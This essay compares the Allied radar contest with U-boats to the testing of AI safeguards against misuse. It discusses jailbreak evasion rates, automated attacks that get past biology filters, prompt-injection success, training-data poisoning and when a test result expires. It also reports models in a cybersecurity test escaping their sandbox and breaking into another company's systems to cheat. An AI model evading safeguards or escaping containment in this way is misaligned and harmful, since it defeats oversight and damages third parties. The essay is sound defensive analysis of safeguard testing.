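The danger can also grow while the percentage of ability that attackers lose stays the same. Suppose last year's model completed 40 per cent of a set of dangerous tasks without safeguards, and this year's completes 90 per cent. If attackers lose a third of the new model's ability by evading its safeguards, they can still complete 60 per cent of the tasks, more than last year's model could without safeguards. Developers should therefore report what attackers can still do as well as the percentage they lose.

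### Moving to a weaker model

Attackers can avoid this loss by using a different model. In FAR.AI's tests, finding a universal jailbreak cost more than 200 times as much for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as for Grok 4.5. Making the first two models twice as hard to jailbreak would change almost nothing for an attacker whose task Grok 4.5 can do, but it could matter to one who needs an ability that only the stronger models have.

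Open-weight models, which attackers can run without filters, limit the benefit further. The UK AI Security Institute has put the leading ones four to seven months behind closed models on cybersecurity tasks. In the invented case above, attackers could complete 60 per cent of the tasks by jailbreaking the new model. If an open-weight model can complete 55 per cent, even perfect safeguards on the closed model would bring the attackers down only to 55. Let U be the share they could complete with the closed model if it had no safeguards, E the share after evading its safeguards, and W the share with the best alternative. The safeguards then reduce what attackers can do by

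U − max(E, W),

where max means the larger of the two numbers. Here that is 90 − 60, or 30 percentage points, and better safeguards could add at most another five.

W rises as open-weight models improve. If they stay four to seven months behind closed models, they will be able to do what today's closed models can in about that time, and the closed models' safeguards will have delayed misuse by several months. That delay can be valuable if defenders use it to find and repair software flaws. The four-to-seven-month estimate is for cybersecurity, so it may not hold for biology, and some attackers will lack the skill or computers to run a large model themselves.

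### Reporting a company's gain and the total effect

The US Navy could add up the ships sunk in every area, but an AI company usually sees only the misuse of its own models. It can still estimate how much displacement might reduce the benefit of a new safeguard. Suppose 1,000 people a month try to misuse a company's model and 10 per cent succeed. After the company adds a safeguard, 200 keep trying and 5 per cent of them succeed. Tests show that people like the 800 who left would succeed 6 per cent of the time with the easiest alternative.

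| What the other 800 attackers do | Successes with this company's model | Successes elsewhere | Total | Fall in total misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All give up | 10 | 0 | 10 | 90% |
| 300 give up and 500 move | 10 | 30 | 40 | 60% |
| All move | 10 | 48 | 58 | 42% |

The company's own figures show a 90 per cent fall in every row. It should report that figure together with the range of 42 to 90 per cent for the total, even if it doesn't know how many people moved. The range depends on the success rate with the alternative model, so the company should test that model too. If people succeeded with it 15 per cent of the time and all 800 moved, there would be 130 successes instead of the original 100. The U-boats that moved to the Gulf of Mexico likewise sank far more ships per boat than boats had been sinking on the coast they left.

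Companies could narrow the range by sharing the dates of major safeguard changes and their monthly counts of detected misuse. If attacks on one company's model rise just after another strengthens its defences, displacement is a possible cause, though a new model or a widely shared jailbreak could produce the same rise. Nobody can count misuse on privately run open-weight models this way, so when a capable one is available, the bottom row of the table is a sensible figure for a company to plan with.

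## Deciding when a test result has expired

Attackers who stay with a well-defended model will look for a way past its safeguards, and a test result is useful only until they find one. To make a defence obsolete, attackers have to notice it, understand it, develop a countermeasure and use it widely. Analysts who date each step separately can see which delay kept the defence working and judge whether the next defence is likely to last as long.

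### Dating the radar contest

The dates for the two later Allied radars come from *Employment of Search Radar in Relations to Enemy Countermeasures*.

| | 10-centimetre radar | 3-centimetre radar |
|---|---|---|
| Use against U-boats | From early 1943 | Few results before the Germans began their reply |
| Germans obtain a set | March 1943, at Rotterdam | January 1944, from a bomber lost over Berlin |
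| Germans expect it at sea | September 1943 | Soon after the bomber's loss |
| Effective receivers | April 1944 | Installation starts in late spring 1944 |

As losses rose in 1943, the Germans became convinced that Allied aircraft had a new detection device, but they took a long time to work out that it was 10-centimetre radar. They suspected an infrared detector and experimented with paints that would not reflect infrared. They also built a better search receiver, but it covered only the wavelengths of the older radar. Then they decided that aircraft were homing on signals from the U-boats' own Metox receivers, and banned the receivers. U-boat captains distrusted the replacement receiver too.

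The German air force had captured an intact 10-centimetre radar set in March, and scientists soon worked out how it performed, but the navy didn't learn of it until September. Morse and Kimball thought only a "criminal lack of liaison" between the two services' technical staffs could explain the delay. If the navy had heard at once and development had taken just as long, effective receivers would have arrived around October 1943.

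The Germans therefore had no effective technical reply to the radar for more than a year. But results from the air fell at the end of the summer of 1943, and receivers caused only a small part of that fall. The U-boats had begun to stay submerged as much as possible, which required no knowledge of the radar's wavelength. An analyst who waited for an effective German receiver before declaring the old results out of date would have been about seven months late.

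The 3-centimetre radar gave a much shorter advantage. The Germans found one on a bomber, assumed that patrol aircraft would soon carry it too, and started work on a receiver before the radar had achieved much at sea. They began installing the receiver, called Tunis, four or five months after the bomber was lost, though by then most crews were relying on the Schnorchel.

How long a defence lasts also depends on the date you count from. Coastal Command was using metre-wave radar in September 1941, and the Germans had known since the start of the war that such radar was possible. They concluded that the Allies were using it to hunt U-boats only in the summer of 1942, when night attacks with searchlights made it a serious threat. Metox, the German receiver that detected this radar, appeared a year after the trial off Brest but only about three months after the searchlight attacks began. A new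 AI filter may likewise last a long time because few attackers have run into it, and then fail quickly once many have.

### Moving too early or too late

Admiral Ernest King, who commanded the US Fleet, wrote in his final report that the side which countered quickly, before its opponent had perfected a new weapon, had a decided advantage. But a side can also counter too quickly. Some aircraft switched off their radar for fear of German receivers before they needed to, which Morse and Kimball estimated made them two or three times less effective. Records from the western Atlantic showed that the value of radar relative to eyesight changed little until the end of the war.

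The right moment to abandon a method depends on how much a side loses by giving it up. In an invented example, crews using radar sight 12 U-boats a month when no boat has a receiver and none when every boat has one. Crews without radar always sight four a month. The Germans fit receivers to the fleet at a steady rate over a year, so sightings with radar fall to four a month by the end of the eighth month.

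| Choice | Sightings in the year |
|---|---|
| Switch radar off at once | 48 |
| Switch it off after eight months | 80 |
| Keep it on all year | 72 |

Switching off at once loses 32 sightings, while never switching off loses only eight. If crews could sight ten boats a month by eye, the best time to switch off would be after two months. Switching off at once would then lose only two sightings, and never switching off would lose 50.

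Commanders rarely know how many of the enemy have a countermeasure, so Morse and Kimball proposed regular trials during operations. In their example, the enemy may be jamming a guided missile, and the anti-jamming device sometimes breaks down. Each month the force uses some missiles with the device and some without it. If the results give one version at least a 90 per cent chance of being better, the force uses it ten times as often as the other. If the evidence is weaker, the force uses the version that looks better twice as often. It drops the other version only if the same result continues for several months and intelligence suggests that it will last.

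Suppose three of ten missiles hit without the device and five of ten hit with it. There is then roughly an 80 per cent chance that the device helps, so the force would fit it to two-thirds of its missiles. If 12 of 40 hit without it and 19 of 40 hit with it, the chance would be about 95 per cent, and the force would fit it to about nine missiles in ten. It would fire the rest without the device to keep testing whether the enemy is still jamming. The trials need to be recent as well as numerous, because results from before and after a change in the enemy's tactics should not be added together.

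A side can prepare a countermeasure well before using it. American researchers had finished most of their calculations and tests on noisemakers before the Germans first used the acoustic torpedo in operations. An AI company can similarly build and test a replacement filter while the current one still works. Waiting to switch it on avoids extra false positives and gives attackers no chance to practise against it.

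Deciding when to introduce a new measure involves a similar choice, because the first use gives the enemy a chance to notice it. Suppose a factory equips ten aircraft a month with a new radar, and the enemy counters it 12 months after the first use. Using each aircraft as soon as it is ready gives 780 aircraft-months before the enemy counters the radar. Waiting three months, until 40 aircraft are ready, gives 1,140. But ships go without protection in the meantime, and the enemy may learn the secret anyway, as the Germans did from the bomber over Berlin.

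### Four versions of a safeguard

Developers can estimate how soon attackers will adapt to an AI safeguard by paying people to attack it. A bug bounty, for example, rewards outsiders for finding and reporting weaknesses. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report such tests on four versions of Anthropic's filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

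| Version | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| First check uses the model's internal signals | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

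The newer versions seem harder to beat. Attackers found eight high-risk jailbreaks in about a million attempts on the last three versions combined. If those versions were no harder to beat than the oldest, there would be less than a 5 per cent chance of such a lopsided result. But the table isn't enough to rank the newer versions against each other. One jailbreak in 198,000 attempts is consistent with a true rate from about 0.1 to 28 per million. The bounty's rewards and questions also changed between the second and third versions.

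Four jailbreaks for the first version got answers to all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one jailbreak did so for the second version, and it took 100 hours to find. Bounty participants found none for the third and last version in an estimated 1,736 hours. By the rule of three, finding one would take more than about 580 hours on average, but only for people with similar skills and tools. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the third version, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty's result was therefore already too optimistic for those attackers when the paper appeared in January 2026.

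In May, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reported an automated attack that evaded deployed biology filters 92 to 100 per cent of the time on three successive Claude models. One was Sonnet 4.5, the same model that the last version in the table had guarded, though Anthropic may have updated its filters between the two tests. The January result could still hold for people working by hand, but it was no longer a reliable guide to what well-resourced attackers could do.

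### From report to repair

After attackers find a jailbreak, the harm depends on how many of them use it before the developer stops it. A 2026 case gives a rough idea of how long a fix can take. Researchers at Amazon reported a way to get Claude Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, once, to provide an exploit. The US government then imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw the model. Poireault reports that the government lifted the controls 19 days later, after Anthropic had trained a new filter. Those 19 days also included government testing and negotiation, so the fix itself may have taken less time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work.

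After the repair, the new filter flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic also opened a programme for researchers to submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. A bounty or reporting programme gets jailbreaks fixed sooner only if somebody acts on the reports. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reports one researcher's complaint that a jailbreak still works and that the company does not answer emails about it. The researcher had described several bypasses in July, and the complaint appeared in December. One person's account cannot establish how Anthropic usually handles reports, but a company could show this by publishing the median time from report to repair and the number of reports still open.

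Repairs can be much quicker in principle. The hypothetical developer in the example safety case updates its safeguards every 24 hours to stop new jailbreaks. This is hard to test realistically, because a red-teamer who finds a universal jailbreak could use it on the whole list of harmful requests in an afternoon, while a real attacker would spend much of the day on other work, such as trying out the answers. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest that the developer apply the repair during the test as soon as the red-teamer has made as many successful requests as a real attacker could make in a day. If red-teamers rarely find jailbreaks, the developer can test the repair process separately on a larger set of cases in which they succeeded.

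*Rapid Response* (2024), an early study of this approach, holds that developers can rely on it only if they find new jailbreaks and update their systems quickly, and if no single failure can do great harm. A company can use quick repairs against a scam that needs thousands of messages, but they offer much less protection if one answer completes a plan for a biological weapon.

Fast repair matters most for jailbreaks that spread. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) models this spread by assuming that people are more likely to use jailbreaks with more votes on a public website, so a few come to dominate and others later replace them. Votes only approximate actual use, and skilled attackers may never post their methods. Suppose ten people use a jailbreak in its first week and the number doubles each week. Repairing the flaw after one week limits total use to ten person-weeks, while repairing it after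 four weeks allows 150.

### Setting the expiry

A developer can set the conditions for expiry when it reports the test. The report should identify the exact model, filters and settings, along with the attackers' skill, tools, information and budget. It should then list the events that would make the result unreliable.

| Event | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model | Each layer and the complete system, plus what the model can do without safeguards |
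| Changed filter | Stored attacks, harmless requests and a fresh adaptive attack |
| Public exploit | That method and variants of it, on every product that shares the filter |
| Cheaper or better automated attacker | The adaptive test, with the new tool and the original budget |
| Safeguard found switched off | Every route to the model, and the records from the period without protection |
| Easier steps outside the AI system | The risk estimate, even if the filter's score has not changed |

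A loosened filter needs a new test as much as a new filter does. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that the model could give a malicious actor significant help and that dangerous and beneficial biology are often hard to tell apart. When the company made the filter block less in August, the results for the stricter version no longer described the product. A retest would have needed new attacks as well as stored ones, because only new attempts could find methods that the stricter filter had made pointless.

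A safeguard can also fail without any attacker. *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic found its filters for biological weapons had been off for 11 months on platforms its contractors used. Testing the filter on the public product would not have revealed this. The company could expose such a gap much sooner by sending a harmless test message that every filter should block through every platform each day.

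The last row of the table is based on the AI Security Institute's warning that parts of a harmful plan outside the AI system may become easier. If nine in ten novices used to fail a laboratory task and only five in ten fail it now, the same number of dangerous answers would lead to five times as many successes.

Some changes happen without a visible event, so every result also needs a latest date. Let D be the longest time the developer is willing to leave a serious jailbreak unrepaired, R the time a repair takes and T the time between tests. If a test always finds the jailbreak, then

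T + R ≤ D.

With a limit of 30 days and a repair time of 19, tests can be at most 11 days apart. If each test independently has a 50 per cent chance of finding the jailbreak, four tests within those 11 days would give about a 94 per cent chance. But few developers could run a full expert test every three days. They could instead combine frequent automated tests with a permanent bounty, or shorten the repair time. Cutting it from 19 days to five would leave 25 days to find the jailbreak instead of 11.

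Retesting too often wastes experts' time, so the developer can first check a claimed jailbreak on a small set of requests. If the jailbreak works, the old result has expired, at least for attackers who can copy the method. If it fails, the developer should check with whoever reported it before dismissing the claim, because a small mistake in copying the method could make a working jailbreak fail.

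### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Secrecy helped keep the 10-centimetre radar effective, since the Germans spent months trying to counter devices that did not exist. Morse and Kimball also advised keeping quiet about weak points found in an enemy's weapon, because the enemy could often fix them easily. Attackers keep quiet about working jailbreaks too, so a developer can't take a lack of public reports as evidence that its safeguard still works.

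Hiding a safeguard's design stops some attacks, as it did in the MELON tests, but only until the design leaks. Hiding the safeguard's existence can also harm legitimate users. Fable 5 launched with a policy of secretly giving less effective help with some requests about developing advanced AI (Willison, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, 2026). Users who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model had made a mistake or the policy had weakened the answer, so they could not report false positives.

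According to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, AI researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage", and the company made the safeguard visible. This also gave attackers some feedback, but for a filter with many false positives, the gain to honest users is probably worth it. Silence is easier to justify when a refusal would reveal exactly which part of a dangerous request to change. In that case, the developer can give a general notice without the reason.

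Outsiders can also put pressure on companies to repair flaws. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) describes flaws in software built on a standard Anthropic introduced for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Fixes were available for all five flaws researchers had publicly identified, but many of the dozens they had reported privately were still unfixed. These were ordinary software flaws, not jailbreaks. Publicity may have hurried the fixes, but security researchers often wait for a fix before they publish, which would produce the same pattern.

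Developers can let outsiders check a safeguard without telling every attacker how to beat it. They can give selected testers full access and publish the results, the test date, the false-positive rate and the conditions under which the results expire, while keeping working jailbreaks and the filter's exact rules private. An agreed deadline for publishing a reported weakness, with extra time if the repair proves difficult, would stop a company from using secrecy to avoid fixing it. The deadline is harder to apply to open-weight models because the developer cannot repair copies people have already downloaded.

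Companies' published safety policies leave much of this unspecified. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of them against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent and the highest was 34 per cent. They recommend that companies keep checking their safeguards, because new attack methods can make them outdated even if the model stays the same. They also found that vague commitments made it hard to tell whether a company had kept them. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own policies, which may give them a reason to stay vague. Outsiders could easily check a commitment to retest within 14 days of a confirmed public jailbreak, and attackers would learn almost nothing about the filter from it.

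## Where the comparison with the U-boat war fails

Fisher's *Numbers are Essential*, a study of the spring of 1943, counts 186 German attack boats on the Atlantic front line that May. They all answered to one headquarters, and a crew that made a serious mistake often died. People who misuse AI models have no common commander, can usually try again after a failure and can copy one another's methods at once. Methods that worked against the U-boats because of these differences may not work for AI safeguards.

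### Many attackers instead of one command

On 24 May 1943 U-boat Command ordered its boats out of the North Atlantic, and in a separate order it told them to stay submerged in poor visibility. Because one headquarters could change a whole fleet's behaviour within days, Sternhell and Thorndike could divide the campaign into periods with fairly uniform tactics. Nobody can give such an order to people who misuse AI. Some may drop a method this month and others next year, so analysts will seldom find a date that separates old tactics from new ones.

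Testers can instead divide attackers by type, because the same answer may be useless to a novice but give an equipped laboratory the one thing it lacks. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that testers specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before they begin. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without the model.

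The U-boats in a pack also sank unequal numbers of ships. A pack of 16 boats sank 15 ships from convoy SC 107, an average of about one each, but U-402 alone sank five. The same boat sank six of the 11 ships lost from convoy SC 118. Fisher attributes most sinkings in convoy battles to the two or three boldest commanders in a pack, whose attacks disorganised the escorts and let the other boats reach the convoy.

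The wartime lesson of breaking results down by attacker still applies. Suppose 990 novices each have a 0.1 per cent chance of success and ten experts each have a 20 per cent chance. The novices would produce about one success and the experts two. A filter that stopped every novice and no experts would stop 99 per cent of attackers but only about a third of the successes.

### Failures that cost almost nothing

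From July 1943 to May 1944, the Germans lost about two U-boats for every ship they sank in the Atlantic. A failed attempt can cost an AI attacker far less. FAR.AI used random search to make at least 40,000 attempts on Grok 4.5 for about $3,700, or at most about nine cents each. At that price, an attacker who succeeded once in 1,000 attempts would spend about $90 per success.

A defence can therefore stop nearly every attempt and still fail. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers given ten tries at prompt injection succeeded about half the time. If the tries were independent, each had about a 7 per cent chance of success, so a defence that stopped 93 per cent of single attempts would still have failed against about half the attackers. Success per attacker or per dollar is a better measure here than success per attempt.

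The wartime conversion from U-boats sunk to ships saved doesn't apply to banned accounts, because someone who loses an account may open another the same day. If replacing the account adds one day to a 30-day plan, the ban has delayed the attacker by about 3 per cent.

An attacker who is caught can't always just try again, since identity checks can make a new account hard to get and an arrest can end the plan. A developer should measure how long a ban keeps people away and use that figure, as Clymer and colleagues do with the time penalty in their safety case.

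### Methods that spread at once

New German equipment spread slowly because factories had to build it and crews had to install it. At an invented rate of 20 boats a month, fitting a receiver to all 186 boats would take more than nine months, and the Allies might notice the decline in radar contacts long before the work was finished. A jailbreak may be just a piece of text that hundreds of people can use the day someone posts it, with no warning in the previous month's figures.

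U-boat tactics could spread almost as fast as a published jailbreak, because headquarters could send them by radio. The order to stay submerged is therefore a closer parallel to a jailbreak than the search receiver is. Dating each step of the attackers' adaptation still helps, but a developer can't count on a long gap between when a jailbreak is discovered and when it is widely used. It has to look for newly discovered jailbreaks through its own testers, bounties and public forums.

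### Disasters too rare to count

U-boats sank 108 Allied ships in March 1943. If the sinkings had been independent, chance alone would have moved that monthly total by about 20 per cent either way. Sinkings came in clusters, so the real uncertainty was larger, but analysts could still see a big change within a few months. They could also treat ships as roughly interchangeable, since a good month could follow a bad one and shipyards could replace the losses.

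Unlike sinkings in the U-boat war, the worst AI misuse is too rare to measure from records, and society could not recover from it. Suppose one policy would allow ten attacks a year that each kill one person, and another would create a yearly chance of one in 100,000 of an attack that kills a million. Both add ten expected deaths a year. Records would soon show whether the estimate for the first policy was right, but the second could look safe for centuries. A government might also reject the second policy because society could not recover from the attack.

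The rule of three shows how little a record without disasters proves. After n independent trials without a disaster, the 95 per cent upper limit on the chance of disaster in each trial is about 3/n. The table applies this limit to serious attempts at an attack, assuming ten a year.

| Attempts without a success | Years needed | Upper limit on the chance per attempt | Successes that limit would allow |
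|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 10% | 1 a year |
| 300 | 30 | 1% | 1 in 10 years |
| 3,000 | 300 | 0.1% | 1 in 100 years |
| 30,000 | 3,000 | 0.01% | 1 in 1,000 years |

Counting years instead of attempts doesn't help much. After three years without a successful attack, a developer still could not rule out an average of one a year. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent a year, the chance of a decade without one is about 90 per cent. If the yearly chance is 5 per cent, it is still about 60 per cent.

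Even these limits are too optimistic when the trials aren't independent. If 1,000 failed attempts came from ten groups whose members all used the same method, they may provide little more evidence than ten trials, and the upper limit would be about 26 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent. The count also restarts with each new model. Sternhell and Thorndike could begin a new period whenever U-boat tactics changed and still have hundreds of sinkings to analyse, but a developer who divides a record with no successful attacks into periods learns less about each one.

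Testers need far fewer trials if they split the attack into steps, as the convoy analysts did. To show that an attempt has less than a one in 10,000 chance of success by testing whole attacks, they would need about 30,000 attempts with no successes. They could instead show that fewer than 1 per cent of attackers get past the safeguards, and that fewer than 1 per cent of those who do could complete the rest of the plan. Multiplying these limits gives the same one in 10,000, and each needs about 300 trials with no successes, or 600 in total. Each limit has up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so there is up to a 10 per cent chance that at least one is. The multiplication is valid only if the people in the second group of trials are as capable as attackers who beat the safeguards.

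Results can also differ greatly between the steps. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage task. The second result is reassuring about those models, but a trial of that size can miss a moderate effect, and today's models are much stronger.

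Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Testing steps cannot remove this asymmetry, so for the most serious harms a developer needs to assume more capable attackers than it has seen. Ordinary cybercrime is different, because companies detect hundreds of cases a year and can average them much as the navies averaged sinkings.

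### What an AI company can do that a navy could not

Some differences favour the defender. The Allies had no record of most of the acoustic torpedoes that missed, but a company that runs its own model can keep every request, including the attacks that failed. It can then run a new detector on last year's conversations, whereas a new radar could detect only U-boats that were within range when it was used. The company's logs still don't record what users intended or what they did with the answers.

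Developers can also change a hosted model quickly. According to Zhang, they can still update the filters, monitor use, withdraw access and shut the system down. Coastal Command had to repaint its aircraft one by one, while a new filter can protect every copy of a hosted model almost at once. A bad update spreads just as fast, so it is sensible to try each update on a small share of accounts first.

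AI developers' largest advantage over Coastal Command is that they can run experiments more easily. Coastal Command's radar trial off Brest took 1,069 flying hours and produced 11 contacts. A developer can send the same thousands of stored attacks to two versions of a filter, so that only the filter differs. People can also supply many new attacks. Bengio and colleagues mention a study that collected more than 60,000 successful prompt injections from the public. The wartime practice of changing one thing at a time therefore works better for AI than it did at sea.

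Attackers can run cheap experiments too. Bengio and colleagues cite some evidence that getting around safeguards is becoming cheaper relative to building and maintaining them. In one of their examples, 250 malicious documents in a model's training data can be enough to make it misbehave in response to certain prompts. This is a different kind of attack from a jailbreak, so it is weak evidence about the cost of misuse.

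Tests of AI safeguards can be dangerous in a way that searching for a dummy Schnorchel was not. CSIS reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get information that helped them cheat. Such a failure could happen each time a test is run, and a test may be run thousands of times, so the experiment's budget should include containment.

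Releasing a model's weights removes most of these advantages. The developer can no longer see requests, fix the copies people have downloaded, or ban anyone. Attackers can practise in private for as long as they like, much as German scientists could study the radar they took from a crashed bomber. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

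When people run an open-weight model on another company's computers, that company can keep logs and add filters, but a determined attacker can avoid such hosts. The developer's last good opportunity to test is before release, and the test should allow attackers to retrain the model and remove its safeguards. Zhang suggests fixing the assumptions about attackers in advance, as medical researchers do with their plans for analysing a trial, so that a developer can't assume a weaker attacker after seeing the results.

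### How much the wartime analysts contributed

The wartime record has its own weakness because analysts such as Morse, Kimball and Waddington wrote much of it. They knew the operations at first hand, but they also had reason to remember the advice that worked.

Admirers of Blackett give the highest estimate of the scientists' importance. RealClearHistory's *How Scientists Sank the U-Boat* (2013), a review of Stephen Budiansky's book *Blackett's War*, says the outcome of the war "hung on" their work. McCue, reviewing the same book, gives a good example of what they could do. Aircraft at first dropped depth charges set to explode at 100 to 150 feet, the depth a U-boat could reach in the average of 50 seconds between its dive and the attack. But the boat could also turn in any direction in that time, so crews spread their depth charges widely and damaged few boats.

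The physicist E. J. Williams, who worked with Blackett, realised that the average U-boat was too hard to hit. Crews could aim accurately only at boats that had dived late and were still near the surface. Williams therefore recommended setting depth charges to explode at a shallower depth and dropping them in a tighter pattern. McCue credits the change with a major increase in the share of successful attacks. It needed no new weapon, and better codebreaking or more shipyards probably could not have produced the same improvement.

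Convoy size is a less certain case. Waters, a former naval staff historian, calls Blackett's finding about it the master key to victory but denies that it was new (*Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945*, 2023, first published in the 1990s). Waters argues that commanders in the age of sail already knew the value of large convoys. In 1918, Atlantic convoys averaged 15 ships and those on the Mediterranean route 7.5, and the smaller convoys had exactly twice the loss rate, as one would expect if each successful attack sank one ship. Waters thinks Blackett's group could have established the rule within hours, a year earlier, if they had known of these records in the basement below them.

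Waters's own story makes this doubtful, because the records alone were not enough for him. He noticed the difference in loss rates and puzzled over it for several years, until a physicist in the Admiralty's operational research department explained it in a brief conversation. Two averages from different seas are also weak evidence for a general rule, since the number of U-boats and the strength of the escorts may have differed. Another part of the series in The Naval Review does show that the navy could ignore a correct analysis. Early in 1918, the navy printed a reserve officer's mathematical study of convoy defence and took no notice of it.

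Other historians question the picture of scientists correcting ignorant officers. Thomas (2007) argues in *The heuristics of war* that military planning already had sophisticated methods, which the scientists studied and worked within. CASTAC's *Negotiating Expertise* quotes a 1953 lecture in which Blackett rejected the idea of a "bright scientist suddenly intervening and telling the experts what to do". In The Santiago Boys' 2021 interview *David Edgerton*, the historian attributes the analysts' fame partly to politics. He says that left-wing scientists valued operational research as a tool for planning an economy, and that after the war some leading scientists played down what he considers science's more important contribution, creating new weapons.

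Commanders did not always follow the analysts' advice, either. McCue describes how Blackett's recommendations on using heavy bombers against U-boats had little influence on the rival services. Air Marshal John Slessor objected that nobody could forecast a battle "by doing sums". The British adopted something close to the recommended policy only because the United States insisted on how they should use American-built aircraft. McCue judges that events in the Bay of Biscay mostly matched the analysts' predictions. Waters disagrees about the value of hunting U-boats there, because aircraft escorting convoys sank more U-boats per hour flown and per aircraft lost.

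The most direct rival explanation for the victory of May 1943 is Fisher's, that the Allies had many more ships and aircraft. Radar, codebreaking and training changed little between the defeats of March and the victories of May. But the average escort grew from 6.8 to 7.9 warships, six new support groups joined the battle, and the number of very-long-range aircraft rose from 18 to 35. Support groups reinforced 20 of the 22 convoys that sailed between 6 April and 19 May. In that period, excluding the battle for convoy ONS 5, the Germans sank six ships from the transatlantic convoys and lost 13 U-boats.

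The timing is good evidence that the reinforcements tipped the balance, but not that the other causes were unimportant. Fisher cites Blackett's view that a convoy battle was an unstable equilibrium, in which a small advantage could decide the outcome. If so, years of improvements in radar and training may have brought the Allies close to the point where more escorts made the difference. Blackett's group had also worked out why a large escort was so effective, so the analysts' work and the extra ships are not entirely separate explanations.

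The importance of codebreaking is also disputed. Keegan (2007) points out in *The Battle of the Atlantic* that the British were often reading German messages in real time during the great convoy battles of early 1943, yet those months include both the worst defeats and the victory. *Derek Law's Bibliography* summarises the historian W. J. R. Gardner's view that decoded messages were useful and very occasionally crucial, but only one part of a complicated campaign. Churchill gave most of the credit to American shipbuilding, according to the International Churchill Society (2024). The historian Clay Blair, quoted in Weapons and Warfare, called the whole U-boat danger "vastly overblown", which would mean there was less of a victory to take credit for.

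The depth-charge advice could have been right even if shipbuilding decided the campaign, so the dispute does little to discredit the analysts' methods. But it does undermine any argument that an AI company will be safe because it employs similar people. German records later confirmed the Allied count of U-boats sunk fairly well, but no record shows what commanders would have done without their scientists. An AI company can create such a record if, before its analysts report, it writes down the safeguard changes it plans to make, and then notes which plans their findings changed.
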